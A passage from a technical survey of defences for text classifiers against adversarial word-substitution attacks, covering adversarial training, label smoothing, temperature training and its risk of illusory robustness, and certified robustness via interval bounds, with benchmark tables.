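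By this argument, some of the benchmark successes still count. People judged 61.5% of TextFooler's texts to be computer-altered but still gave 85.9% of them the right label. Many of these texts would be useless for phishing but good enough for an attacker whose readers don't mind odd wording. The argument is little help to BAE and CLARE, whose main problem is that their edits change the correct label. For example, a spammer has no use for a message that no longer offers anything for sale, however fluent it is.

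A larger obstacle is that most benchmark figures come from film reviews, customer reviews and news topics. It is hard to think of an attacker who would want a program to classify a favourable film review as unfavourable while people still see the praise. Unless the attacker has a plausible aim, nobody can say which changes to the text the attacker could tolerate, and a success rate on film reviews is weak evidence of how well an attack would work on spam. To fill this gap, Chen and colleagues released Advbench, a collection of security datasets, along with a simple rule-based attack meant to imitate real attackers.

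The published success rates may even be too low for attackers who don't need to be subtle. These attackers can make changes that most word-replacement attacks rule out, such as replacing most letters with symbols or adding long passages of padding. The 5% to 14% success rates that Morris and colleagues measured under strict limits would be a poor guide to the risk from such attackers.

An adversarial text can keep its true label and still be useless to the attacker. For example, a spam message with a misspelled web address is still spam, but the spammer makes no money from it because the address doesn't lead readers to the site.

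## Adversarial training

Adversarial training is one way to defend a classifier against altered texts. It trains the model on texts altered to raise its current loss, so the training examples change as the model improves.

### The min-max objective

Let f_θ be a classifier with weights θ, L its loss and A(x) the set of permitted alterations of a text x with the correct label y. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training looks for

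min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches, with the weights held fixed, for the permitted text with the highest loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that text. For example, if a review has a loss of 0.1 and its two permitted rewordings have losses of 0.4 and 1.5, adversarial training uses the rewording with a loss of 1.5, while ordinary training uses the original review. The label y stays the same, so the objective assumes that no permitted change alters the correct label. If A(x) allows "good" to become "bad", the model trains on a wrong label.

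The inner search takes a lot of computation for text, even when it is greedy. TextFooler needed 1,134 queries per IMDB review in its original test, so attacking all 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million queries, and the weights change after every training step. Memory is also a problem. Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that TextFooler's sentence encoder can take up 9 GB on a graphics processor that also has to hold the model in training.

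Researchers have reduced the computation needed for adversarial training in two ways. Some train on altered texts but generate fewer of them or generate them faster. Others leave the words unchanged and perturb the token vectors, which lets them use the gradient to choose each perturbation.

### Training on altered texts

The simplest method is data augmentation: attack the training set once, add the successful texts and train again. Hauser and colleagues did this with TextFooler, which produced 103,026 adversarial texts from AG News and 179,335 from Yelp. They compared it with a method that attacks the current model in every batch, and with their own cheaper procedure, which runs no attack at all. For each batch, their procedure does the following:

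1. It uses the loss gradient to find the most important 40% of the words in each text, leaving out stop words.
2. For each of these words, it lists all words with a cosine similarity above 0.5, using the same synonym vectors as TextFooler.
3. It draws a replacement at random, with a probability proportional to one minus the similarity. A candidate with a similarity of 0.6 is therefore four times as likely as one with 0.9. This imitates attacks, which tend to choose distant words.
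4. It adds the altered batch to the original one and trains on both.

| Training of BERT | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, TextFooler success | AG News, hours | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, TextFooler success | Yelp, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 85.0% | 0.3 | 97.3% | 90.5% | 0.5 |
| Attack once, then retrain | 94.3% | 56.2% | 45 | 96.7% | 95.1% | 57 |
| Attack in every batch | 92.8% | 34.5% | 160 | 95.9% | 59.5% | 108 |
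| Random synonyms | 94.8% | 52.4% | 6 | 97.1% | 29.8% | 9 |

On AG News, training on random synonyms worked about as well as training on a single round of attacks and took an eighth of the time. On Yelp, random synonyms worked best of all, although Hauser and colleagues had to stop the batch-by-batch training there before it converged. The single round of attacks did not help on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suspect that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that the adversarial texts make weak training material. On Yelp, 26% of these texts differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News.

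Yoo and Qi instead made the attack faster. Their attack, A2T, ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's input vector, which takes one backward pass instead of one query per word. It looks up replacements in a precomputed list of neighbours and checks sentence similarity with a DistilBERT model that needs a tenth of the memory. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

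A2T also runs only before each epoch (a full pass through the training data) rather than in every batch, and it stops when it has altered 20% of the texts. The model then trains on the original and altered texts with equal weight. Attacking a larger share of the IMDB reviews did not make BERT more robust.

### Gradient steps on the input vectors

Let X be the matrix of a text's token vectors and δ a matrix of the same size. The inner problem becomes

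max_{‖δ‖_F ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y)

where ‖δ‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of δ. The permitted inputs form a ball of radius ε around the original text. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Madry and colleagues had used to train image classifiers, searches the ball by repeating the step

δ ← Π(δ + α g / ‖g‖_F)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, α is the step length, and Π shrinks δ back to length ε if the step makes it longer than ε. For example, in two dimensions, if δ = (0.6, 0), g = (0, 2), α = 0.8 and ε = 0.75, the step moves δ to (0.6, 0.8). This has length 1, so Π shrinks it to (0.45, 0.6).

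PGD needs a forward and a backward pass for every step, and only the last δ contributes to the change in the weights. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, make use of the intermediate steps as well. The backward pass that yields the gradient for δ can also yield the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. One training step of FreeLB, with K steps on δ, goes as follows:

1. Set every entry of δ₀ to a random number between −ε and ε, divided by the square root of the number of entries. Set G₀ to zero.
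2. For t = 1, …, K, run the classifier on X + δₜ₋₁ and do one backward pass. Then
   - add a share of the weight gradient to the total: Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + (1/K) ∇_θ L(f_θ(X + δₜ₋₁), y)
   - move the perturbation: δₜ = Π(δₜ₋₁ + α g / ‖g‖_F), where g = ∇_δ L(f_θ(X + δₜ₋₁), y).
3. Update the weights once: θ ← θ − τ G_K, where τ is the learning rate.

With K = 3, each weight update uses the average of the gradients at X + δ₀, X + δ₁ and X + δ₂. This amounts to training on a batch three times as large, hence the name "free large-batch".

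FreeLB starts from a random perturbation every time and limits only the total length of δ. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, change both. The same token often plays a similar role in different texts, so TAVAT keeps a table with the latest perturbation of every token in the vocabulary and starts from there. It also scales the perturbation ηᵢ of each token by

nᵢ = ‖ηᵢ‖ / maxⱼ ‖ηⱼ‖

so the tokens that affect the loss most can move furthest. TAVAT adds these token perturbations to one for the whole text, which it updates as FreeLB does.

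Both methods aimed first at accuracy on ordinary text. FreeLB raised BERT's GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4, and TAVAT raised it to 80.9.

### Perturbations that match no word

A point inside the ball almost never corresponds to a real token. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues see this as an advantage, arguing that searching over vectors is strictly stronger than searching over texts because it can make changes that no text could produce.

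That argument holds only if the ball also contains the changes that a text can produce. Li, Xu and colleagues, whose benchmark is described below, give 0.01 as a usual value of ε. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) reports an average distance of 1.48 between the input vectors of two words in pre-trained BERT. Synonyms are closer together than that, but they are unlikely to be 150 times closer. Training with such a small ball therefore covers many changes that an attacker can't make and probably misses the ones available to the attacker.

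ASCC and DNE, both from around 2021, shape the region differently. They use the convex hull of a word's synonyms, meaning all the weighted averages

v = Σⱼ wⱼ e(sⱼ),  wⱼ ≥ 0,  Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

where s₁, s₂, … are the word and its synonyms and e(sⱼ) are their vectors. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "adore" was 0.22 from "love", "like" was 0.41 away and "cherish" 1.00. A ball around "love" that reached "cherish" would extend equally far in every other direction, perhaps as far as "loathe". The hull has the four related words at its corners and leaves out most of the rest.

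ASCC uses the gradient to find the weights wⱼ that give the highest loss and trains on the resulting mixture. DNE also trains on points in the hull, and it classifies a text by combining the predictions for several altered versions.

Yang and colleagues found that ASCC increased the time to train BERT for one epoch on IMDB from 11 minutes to 100. Their method, FTML, avoids the inner search. It adds a term to the loss that pulls each word's input vector towards those of its synonyms and pushes it away from those of randomly chosen other words, up to a fixed distance. If "soup" and "broth" have nearly the same vector, replacing one with the other hardly changes the encoder's input. With FTML, an epoch took 12 minutes, and accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack was 81.2%, compared with 65.1% for ASCC and 16.6% for ordinary training. FTML requires one vector per word, so Yang and colleagues had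 to add whole words to BERT's vocabulary, which nearly doubled its size.

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, apply a similar idea to whole texts. Before fine-tuning, they train the model without labels to move each text's vector towards that of an altered copy and away from those of other texts. This contrastive training reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News only slightly, from 87.6% to 80.7%. Adversarial training in every batch reduced it to 25.1%, and the two together reduced it to 23.5%.

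In their measurements, adversarial training reduced the average distance between the embeddings of an original text and its adversarial version from 2.4 to 0.7, while the distance between different texts stayed at about 4. The model had therefore become less sensitive to the adversarial edits while still separating different texts.

### The 2021 benchmark

Until 2021, most papers tested their defences against different attacks with different limits. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared ten existing methods and a new one on BERT under the same four limits. An attack could try at most 50 replacements per word and change at most 30% of the words on AG News or 10% on IMDB. The altered text needed a sentence similarity to the original of at least 0.84, and the total number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words. Defences that used synonyms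 had to take them from different word vectors than the attacks did.

The table gives accuracy under attack for the methods described above and for FreeLB++, the benchmark's own variant of FreeLB.

| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
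| Augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| TAVAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 45.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% | 19.2% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

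FreeLB++ removes the limit ε on the perturbation δ, so only the number and length of the steps determine how large δ can get. It takes 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. It came first in every test except BERT-Attack on AG News, where several methods did better and RanMASK, a defence based on random masking, led with 49.5%.

The larger perturbation accounts for much of the gain. In a separate test on FreeLB, accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.01, 36.1% with 0.1 and 45.8% with 1. Removing the limit also gave 45.8%, which suggests that the perturbations stayed shorter than 1. Perturbations of that size are shorter than the average distance between two words, but they probably move a word much closer to some of its synonyms.

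Zhu, Gu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in 2022. On IMDB, FreeLB++ with 30 steps kept 49.8% accuracy under TextFooler, against 34.6% for both FreeLB and augmentation. On the short sentences of SST-2, it kept 45.6%, between FreeLB at 42.7% and augmentation at 46.7%.

They then combined altered texts with gradient steps, perturbing the vectors of both the original texts and those in which they had restored the last replaced word. With 30 steps, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 52.5% on SST-2 and 59.0% on IMDB. A single step gave 58.3% on IMDB, presumably because the texts were already close to the decision boundary.

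These results are from 2021 and 2022 and use the base version of BERT, so larger models may not benefit equally. Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark gives a newer comparison.

### When defence and attack share a synonym list

A defence that trains on the attacker's synonym list has an advantage it would lack in practice. Li, Xu and colleagues measured this advantage on AG News. Under the TextFooler attack, a model with ordinary training kept 19.1% accuracy. DNE kept 44.9% when it used the attacker's list and 28.7% when it used its own, while ASCC kept 39.0% and 28.2% in the same two settings. More than half of each method's gain over ordinary training therefore came from sharing the list.

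Even the separate lists overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, which contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms for those words. In the later test by Zhu, Gu and colleagues, undefended BERT kept 30.7% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, while ASCC kept 22.2% and DNE 14.9%.

The same objection applies to FTML's 81.2%, because Yang and colleagues gave the attacks and the defence the same list of up to eight synonyms per word. It also applies to Hauser and colleagues' random synonyms, which they drew using TextFooler's vectors and threshold.

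Gradient steps do not require a synonym list, so they do not depend on the defender's list overlapping with the attacker's. Any two good lists may overlap anyway, because a word has only so many close synonyms. But FreeLB++, which uses gradient steps, scored 51.5% and did better than DNE and ASCC even when those two had the attacker's list.

### Protection against other attacks

Training on the output of one attack might protect a classifier only against that attack. Yoo and Qi tested this by training BERT and RoBERTa with A2T, or with a version that takes its replacements from a masked language model, and then running four other attacks. The attacks' success rate fell in 59 of 64 comparisons, but often only slightly. The table shows the results for BERT trained with standard A2T.

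| Attack | IMDB, success before → after | MR, success before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% |

The protection carries over to all four attacks on full reviews, but it almost disappears on single sentences, except against particle swarm search. One likely reason is that A2T has strict similarity limits, so the model is trained on mild edits and then tested on much cruder ones. Many of those cruder edits also change the meaning of the text, so some of the remaining attacks counted as successful do not show real errors.

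Testing only on stored adversarial texts would have made the trained BERT look far more robust. The trained model correctly classified 94% of the IMDB texts that TextFooler had built against ordinary BERT. But when TextFooler attacked that model directly, it found new edits and still succeeded on 66% of reviews.

Meng and colleagues, who attacked the model in every training batch, found that more of the robustness carried over to attacks not used in training. On AG News, the success rate of PWWS fell from 63.6% to 26.1% and that of BAE from 17.9% to 10.7%. PWWS is a better test of this transfer than TextFooler because it takes its synonyms from a dictionary, whereas TextFooler filters candidates with the same word vectors as the attack used in training.

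Augmentation with stored texts seems to carry over least to other attacks. In Zhu, Gu and colleagues' test on SST-2, it raised accuracy by 14 points under TextFooler but by only one point under BAE. Gradient-based training is not tailored to any particular attack, and it also helped against misspellings. On AG News, FreeLB++ raised accuracy from 23.5% to 55.9% under TextBugger, which both misspells and replaces words.

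### Accuracy on ordinary texts

Adversarial training can lower the clean accuracy of image classifiers by 10 to 15 points, according to work that Zhu, Cheng and colleagues cite. Text classifiers usually lose much less, and some improve. A2T raised clean accuracy in six of eight cases, by at most about half a point, and FreeLB++ raised it by 0.6 points on AG News and 1.1 on IMDB.

Some adversarial training methods lower accuracy on clean text. ASCC lowered BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB by about four points in Li, Xu and colleagues' benchmark and by 11 in Yang and colleagues' test. The version of A2T that uses a masked language model lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases, by up to three points. Yoo and Qi attribute these losses to replacements that fit the sentence but reverse its meaning, so that the model trains on wrong labels.

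Perturbing the vectors too far can do similar damage. When Zhu, Gu and colleagues increased FreeLB++ from 30 steps to 50 on SST-2, clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.0%, and accuracy under TextFooler did not improve.

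## Training for less confident predictions, and how training defences compare

Three alternatives to adversarial training need less computation. They change only the loss, not the training texts or their vectors, so that extreme confidence is rewarded less. They require no attack or synonym list and work with any classifier that ends in a softmax.

### Label smoothing and flooding

Ordinary training gives the correct label a target probability of 1 and all the others 0. The model can always lower its loss a little further by widening the gap between its logits, the scores it computes before the softmax. Label smoothing sets less extreme targets. With C labels and a smoothing strength α, the target for label k and the loss are

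q_k = (1 − α) · [k = y] + α / C  and  L = −Σₖ q_k log p_k

where [k = y] is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With two labels and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The loss is then lowest, at 0.20, when the logit gap is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9. The classifier that labelled "I love ice cream" had a gap of 8.6, for which the smoothed loss would be 0.43.

Adversarial label smoothing usually gives all of α to the label the model currently rates least likely. With two labels, that is nearly always the wrong one, so α = 0.1 produces targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the same as standard smoothing with α = 0.2. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how strongly they smooth on two-label sentiment tasks. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022) report in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* that smoothing makes classifiers harder to fool, whether or not the attacker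 has access to their weights, and reduces highly confident errors on adversarial texts.

Flooding sets a floor for the loss of a whole batch instead of changing the targets. If J is the average loss and b the chosen floor, or flood level, the model minimises

J̃ = |J − b| + b

This equals the ordinary loss when that loss is above b. Below b, the sign of the gradient flips, and training pushes the loss back up. With b = 0.2, a batch with a loss of 0.05 counts as 0.35. A loss of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 for the correct label, so the model can't become almost certain about every text. Flooding-X (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) adds a rule for choosing b, based on whether a weight update that helps on one batch also helps on others.

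### Training at a high temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit l by a number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(l_k / T) / Σᵢ exp(l_i / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Neither changes how the labels rank by probability, so the predicted label stays the same.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) propose training at a high temperature as a defence. At T = 10, a logit gap of 3 gives the correct label a probability of only 0.57. To reach 0.95, the model needs a gap of 29, ten times the gap needed at T = 1. They suggest that wider gaps protect the classifier because an attacker must move the logits further to change the label.

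That argument is incomplete. A network could widen every gap tenfold by multiplying the weights of its last layer by ten. Each edit would then also have ten times the effect on the logits, and the network would give every text, edited or not, the same label as before. Any real gain in robustness must come from other changes in the network. Perhaps a correctly classified text still has a sizeable loss at a high temperature, so it influences the weights for longer. Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to later work.

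The temperature at test time also matters. If the operator trains at T = 10 and then returns to T = 1, a logit gap of 29 gives a probability within about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of 1. A method that softens predictions during training therefore produces an extremely overconfident classifier when the temperature is reset to 1.

### Overconfidence that looks like robustness

Such a classifier is badly calibrated because its confidence is near 100% even where it is often wrong. It can also cause a score-based attack to fail even though its predictions are no harder to change. The table uses invented logits for the earlier review, "The service was slow but the soup was delicious", and gives the same network's probability of "positive" at two temperatures.

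| Replacement | Logit gap | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.953 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| service → assistance | 2.9 | 0.948 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| soup → broth | 1.4 | 0.802 | 1 − 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| delicious → scrumptious | 1.0 | 0.731 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| broth and scrumptious together | −0.6 | 0.354 | 0.000006 |

At T = 1, the probabilities show that "scrumptious" lowers the classifier's confidence most, so TextFooler keeps that word and then adds "broth", which flips the label. At T = 0.05, the differences are too small to store in single precision, where numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the first four probabilities all round to exactly 1. Neither word alone lowers the stored probability, so TextFooler rejects both and never tries them together, although the pair fools the classifier at either temperature.

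Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa in the ordinary way on MR, then deliberately lowered its temperature at test time. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although the classifier still gave every text the same label as before. They also found that TextFooler's rankings of the words in each text with and without the temperature change had an average rank correlation of only 0.29. With two labels and exact arithmetic, the rankings would be identical, so rounding must have caused most of the disruption.

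An attacker who can read the logits can undo the rescaling. Raina and colleagues describe two methods. In the simpler one, the attacker uses labelled texts to find the temperature Tₐ that minimises the average of −log p_y. The attacker then runs the usual attack on a copy of the classifier with its logits divided by Tₐ, and submits the resulting texts to the original. Dividing the logits never changes the predicted label, so any text that fools the copy also fools the original. In the other method, the attacker searches for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. This takes longer, but it was needed for classifiers made extremely underconfident, whose probabilities all lie close to 50%.

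An attacker who sees only probabilities may be able to do the same. The logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities equals their logit gap divided by T. The attacker could therefore recover the gap if the service returned the tiny probability of "negative" in full, but not if it rounded to four decimal places.

Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Some training programs rescale the weight gradient to a fixed length at every step. Updates then stay large even when the loss is tiny, which probably explains why the logits keep growing. The table shows Raina and colleagues' results for DeBERTa on MR under TextFooler, averaged over repeated training runs.

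| Training | Accuracy under attack, scores as returned | Accuracy under attack, recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, temperature lowered at test time | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, fixed-length gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD, fixed-length gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| T = 200, fixed-length gradients | 56.6% | 26.8% |

When tested only with the standard attack, PGD with fixed-length gradients seems to triple the classifier's robustness, but recalibration removes the entire gain.

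High-temperature training keeps part of its gain after recalibration. Its 26.8% accuracy under attack is nine points above ordinary training and also above PGD and FreeLB (19.5%), though it lowers clean accuracy by about one point. The 26.8% figure varied by 4.6 points between runs, and the benefit depends on the data. When Raina and colleagues trained at T = 20 on AG News, accuracy after recalibration fell from 29.5% to 23.5%. With about a tenth of the training texts, it rose from 32.3% to 38.3%.

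### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin compared these methods with adversarial training on the encoders BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a newer embedding model with 567 million parameters. They attacked every text in the test sets with TextFooler and TextBugger. Besides sentiment, their tasks included deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) and whether one follows from the other (SciTail).

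Their own method is a variant of Raina and colleagues' high-temperature training. It raises the temperature slightly when the model is uncertain:

T = 10 + 0.5 · H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is 0 for complete certainty and at most 0.69 for two labels. The table shows BERT's results on SST-2. Training times are for RoBERTa on the same dataset, relative to ordinary training.

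| Training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | TextFooler queries | TextBugger queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% | 90 | 41 | 1.0 |
| PGD | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% | 99 | 43 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 99 | 42 | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 92.6% | 10.7% | 34.3% | 104 | 43 | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 89.8% | 11.6% | 30.4% | 95 | 43 | 1.2 |
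| Label smoothing | 91.8% | 12.3% | 39.2% | 109 | 45 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2% | 15.5% | 39.4% | 111 | 46 | 1.2 |
| T = 10 | 91.7% | 41.6% | 50.9% | 148 | 96 | 1.1 |
| T = 10 plus entropy term | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% | not reported | not reported | 1.1 |

The temperature methods make models far more robust than the other training defences do, and they add almost no training time, whereas PGD multiplied it by between 4 and 10 across three datasets. Their lead is similar on the other encoders. With the entropy term, accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 rose from 7.8% to 48.9% for RoBERTa, from 8.6% to 56.1% for DeBERTa and from 6.6% to 47.6% for BGE-M3. The lead is smaller on SciTail, where BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 44.5% to 52.0% at T = 10 and TAVAT did equally well.

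Adversarial training might have done better with other settings. Wang and Lin used five steps of length 0.03 from a random start of 0.05, which limited perturbations to a size of about 0.2. Larger perturbations had helped FreeLB considerably in the 2021 benchmark, but Wang and Lin did not test FreeLB++, which uses them.

Small differences in the table also mean little. Adversarial label smoothing scored 3 points higher than standard smoothing on BERT and 12 points higher on RoBERTa, but 6 points lower on DeBERTa. The two methods are nearly equivalent on a task with two labels, so most of these differences must come from the choice of α (between 0.1 and 0.5) or from chance.

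With two labels, the entropy term can raise the temperature from 10 to at most 10.35, which seems too little to matter. Yet the variant with this term beat plain T = 10 in all 24 comparisons on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Wang and Lin also contradict themselves about the term, writing in one passage that uncertainty calls for a lower temperature and in another that it calls for a higher one, which matches the formula.

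### Whether the temperature gain is real

Wang and Lin attribute the temperature methods' success to better calibration and cite Raina and colleagues' warning about false robustness. But they do not state which temperature the classifier used during the attacks, or whether the attacker received recalibrated scores. If T stayed at 10, the scores were probably in a normal range and the gain may be real. If T returned to 1, the logits were about ten times too large, and much of the gain could come from rounding.

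Raina and colleagues' results make the second explanation more likely. Both teams trained DeBERTa on MR and attacked it with the TextAttack version of TextFooler. In Wang and Lin's test, training at T = 10 raised accuracy under attack by 38 points, from 9.9% to 47.8%. Raina and colleagues' model gained 39 points before recalibration and 9 after, though they trained at T = 200 with fixed-length gradients, which add further overconfidence. For BERT on MR, both teams used T = 10. Wang and Lin report a gain of 31 points, from 3.9% to 35.3%, while Raina and colleagues found a gain of 5 after recalibration, from 21.0% to 25.9%. Neither paper explains why the undefended classifiers differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

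The query counts support the same conclusion. At T = 10, the average number of TextBugger queries on BERT rose from 41 to 96. A more robust classifier can require more queries because the attack has to try more words before it succeeds or gives up, but other robust classifiers in the benchmark did not require this many. DeBERTa with label smoothing kept 54.5% accuracy under TextBugger, more than BERT at T = 10, and the attack used 48 queries per text.

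TextBugger's similarity limit may explain the difference. Against a classifier with informative scores, the attack accumulates replacements until the text nearly reaches the limit, then rejects most further candidates without querying the classifier. If the scores are all 1, the attack keeps no replacements. Each new candidate is the only change in the text, so it passes the similarity check and requires a query. This would roughly fit the figures, but only a direct test can confirm it.

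By the same measure, the gains from label smoothing look more trustworthy. They are much smaller, at 6 to 9 points for BERT under TextFooler, and the number of queries TextBugger made hardly rose. Smoothing also keeps probabilities well away from both 50% and 100%. However, Wang and Lin did not report a recalibrated attack on these classifiers either.

### Tests that would settle it

The most direct test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. It could use Wang and Lin's classifiers, test sets and attacks unchanged. The tester would fit one temperature on validation texts, run TextFooler on the rescaled logits and submit the resulting texts to the unmodified classifier. If BERT's accuracy on SST-2 stayed at about 43%, miscalibration could not explain the gain. A fall towards 6.6% would show that most of the gain was false. The most likely outcome, based on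 Raina and colleagues' evidence, is a real gain of several points, which might still put the method ahead of PGD and FreeLB as tested here.

A label-only attack would be an independent check, because rescaling never changes the predicted label. Neither team ran one. Such a test should attack the ordinary and temperature-trained classifiers with the same query limit. It should compare the number of words changed as well as the success rate, because the attack's initial random replacement may flip the label of even a fairly robust classifier. If temperature training had made the classifier more robust, the attack should fail more often or end with more words changed.

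A transfer test takes less computation, but it can only show that a robustness gain is false, not confirm that it is real. Raina and colleagues built adversarial texts on ordinary DeBERTa and tried them on a version that an adversarial training method had made overconfident. Attacking that version directly with TextFooler left it with 56.5% accuracy, while the transferred texts left it with 52.5%. With DeepWordBug, the figures were 66.7% and 48.5%. Texts made for another model should normally do less damage than a direct attack, so these results show that the direct search was failing. But the transferred texts still left accuracy far above the 18.4% that TextFooler reached with recalibrated scores. If texts built on ordinary BERT pushed the temperature-trained version below 43%, they would show that its gain was false, but a higher result would be inconclusive.

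## Certified robustness

A classifier that survives TextFooler may still fail against a better search, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness. A certificate removes that doubt for a single text. It is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every text in a stated set A(x), however someone searches that set. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof. For the same set of changes,

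certified accuracy ≤ accuracy on the worst text in A(x) ≤ accuracy under attack

A model's accuracy under a particular attack can be much higher than its accuracy when every permitted change is checked. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, 2019) trained a small character-level network on film-review sentences and allowed up to three typing errors, each replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. A sentence had at most 1.4 million permitted versions, few enough to check them all. After adversarial training with HotFlip, the network kept 74.9% accuracy when HotFlip attacked it, but it labelled every permitted version correctly for only 25.8% of the sentences. One error that HotFlip missed changed "seen" to "sern".

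Checking every permitted version of a text is rarely possible. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) tested IMDB reviews that had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions each. A certificate therefore has to cover all the versions without checking each one.

### Interval bounds

Both teams used interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. For synonym replacements, it works as follows:

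1. For each word, take its vector and those of its permitted replacements, and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box around the vectors.
2. Pass the box through each layer. If a layer computes a · x + b and x lies between l and u, the output lies within |a| · (u − l) / 2 of a · (l + u) / 2 + b. For the product of two ranges, multiply their ends in all four combinations and keep the lowest and highest results.
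3. At the last layer, compare the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label still wins, no permitted text can change the prediction.

The invented vectors from the HotFlip example are "love" (1.0, 0.0), "cherish" (0.9, 1.0), "like" (0.6, 0.1) and "adore" (0.9, 0.2). The box containing them runs from 0.6 to 1.0 in the first coordinate, a, and from 0.0 to 1.0 in the second, b. If the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative" is 2a − b, its lowest value in the box is 2 × 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. Because this is above zero, the label is certain to be "positive" everywhere in the box.

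The lowest score among the four actual words is higher, at 0.8 for "cherish". The box includes the corner (0.6, 1.0), where there is no word. If the classifier subtracted another 0.5 from every score, all four words would still be positive, but the bound would fall to −0.3 and the certificate would fail. A failed certificate therefore doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists.

Ordinary training leaves the ranges far too wide. Jia and colleagues added the worst case to the loss:

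(1 − κ) · (loss on the original text) + κ · (upper bound on the loss over A(x))

They slowly increased κ and the size of the boxes during training. Their networks also learned a transformation of the word vectors that made each group of synonyms fit its box more closely. Without this transformation, the convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development texts. The table shows results for 1,000 IMDB reviews in which an attacker could replace every word with one of up to eight neighbours.

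| Network and training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional, with randomly altered texts | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional, with interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, with interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

For the networks trained with interval bounds, the attack and the certificate give nearly the same accuracy, so the convolutional network's true robust accuracy lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Its clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Training took two to four times as long as usual, but certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

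Giving all synonyms the same vector can merge words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, the neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in a single group that contained both "good" and "bad".

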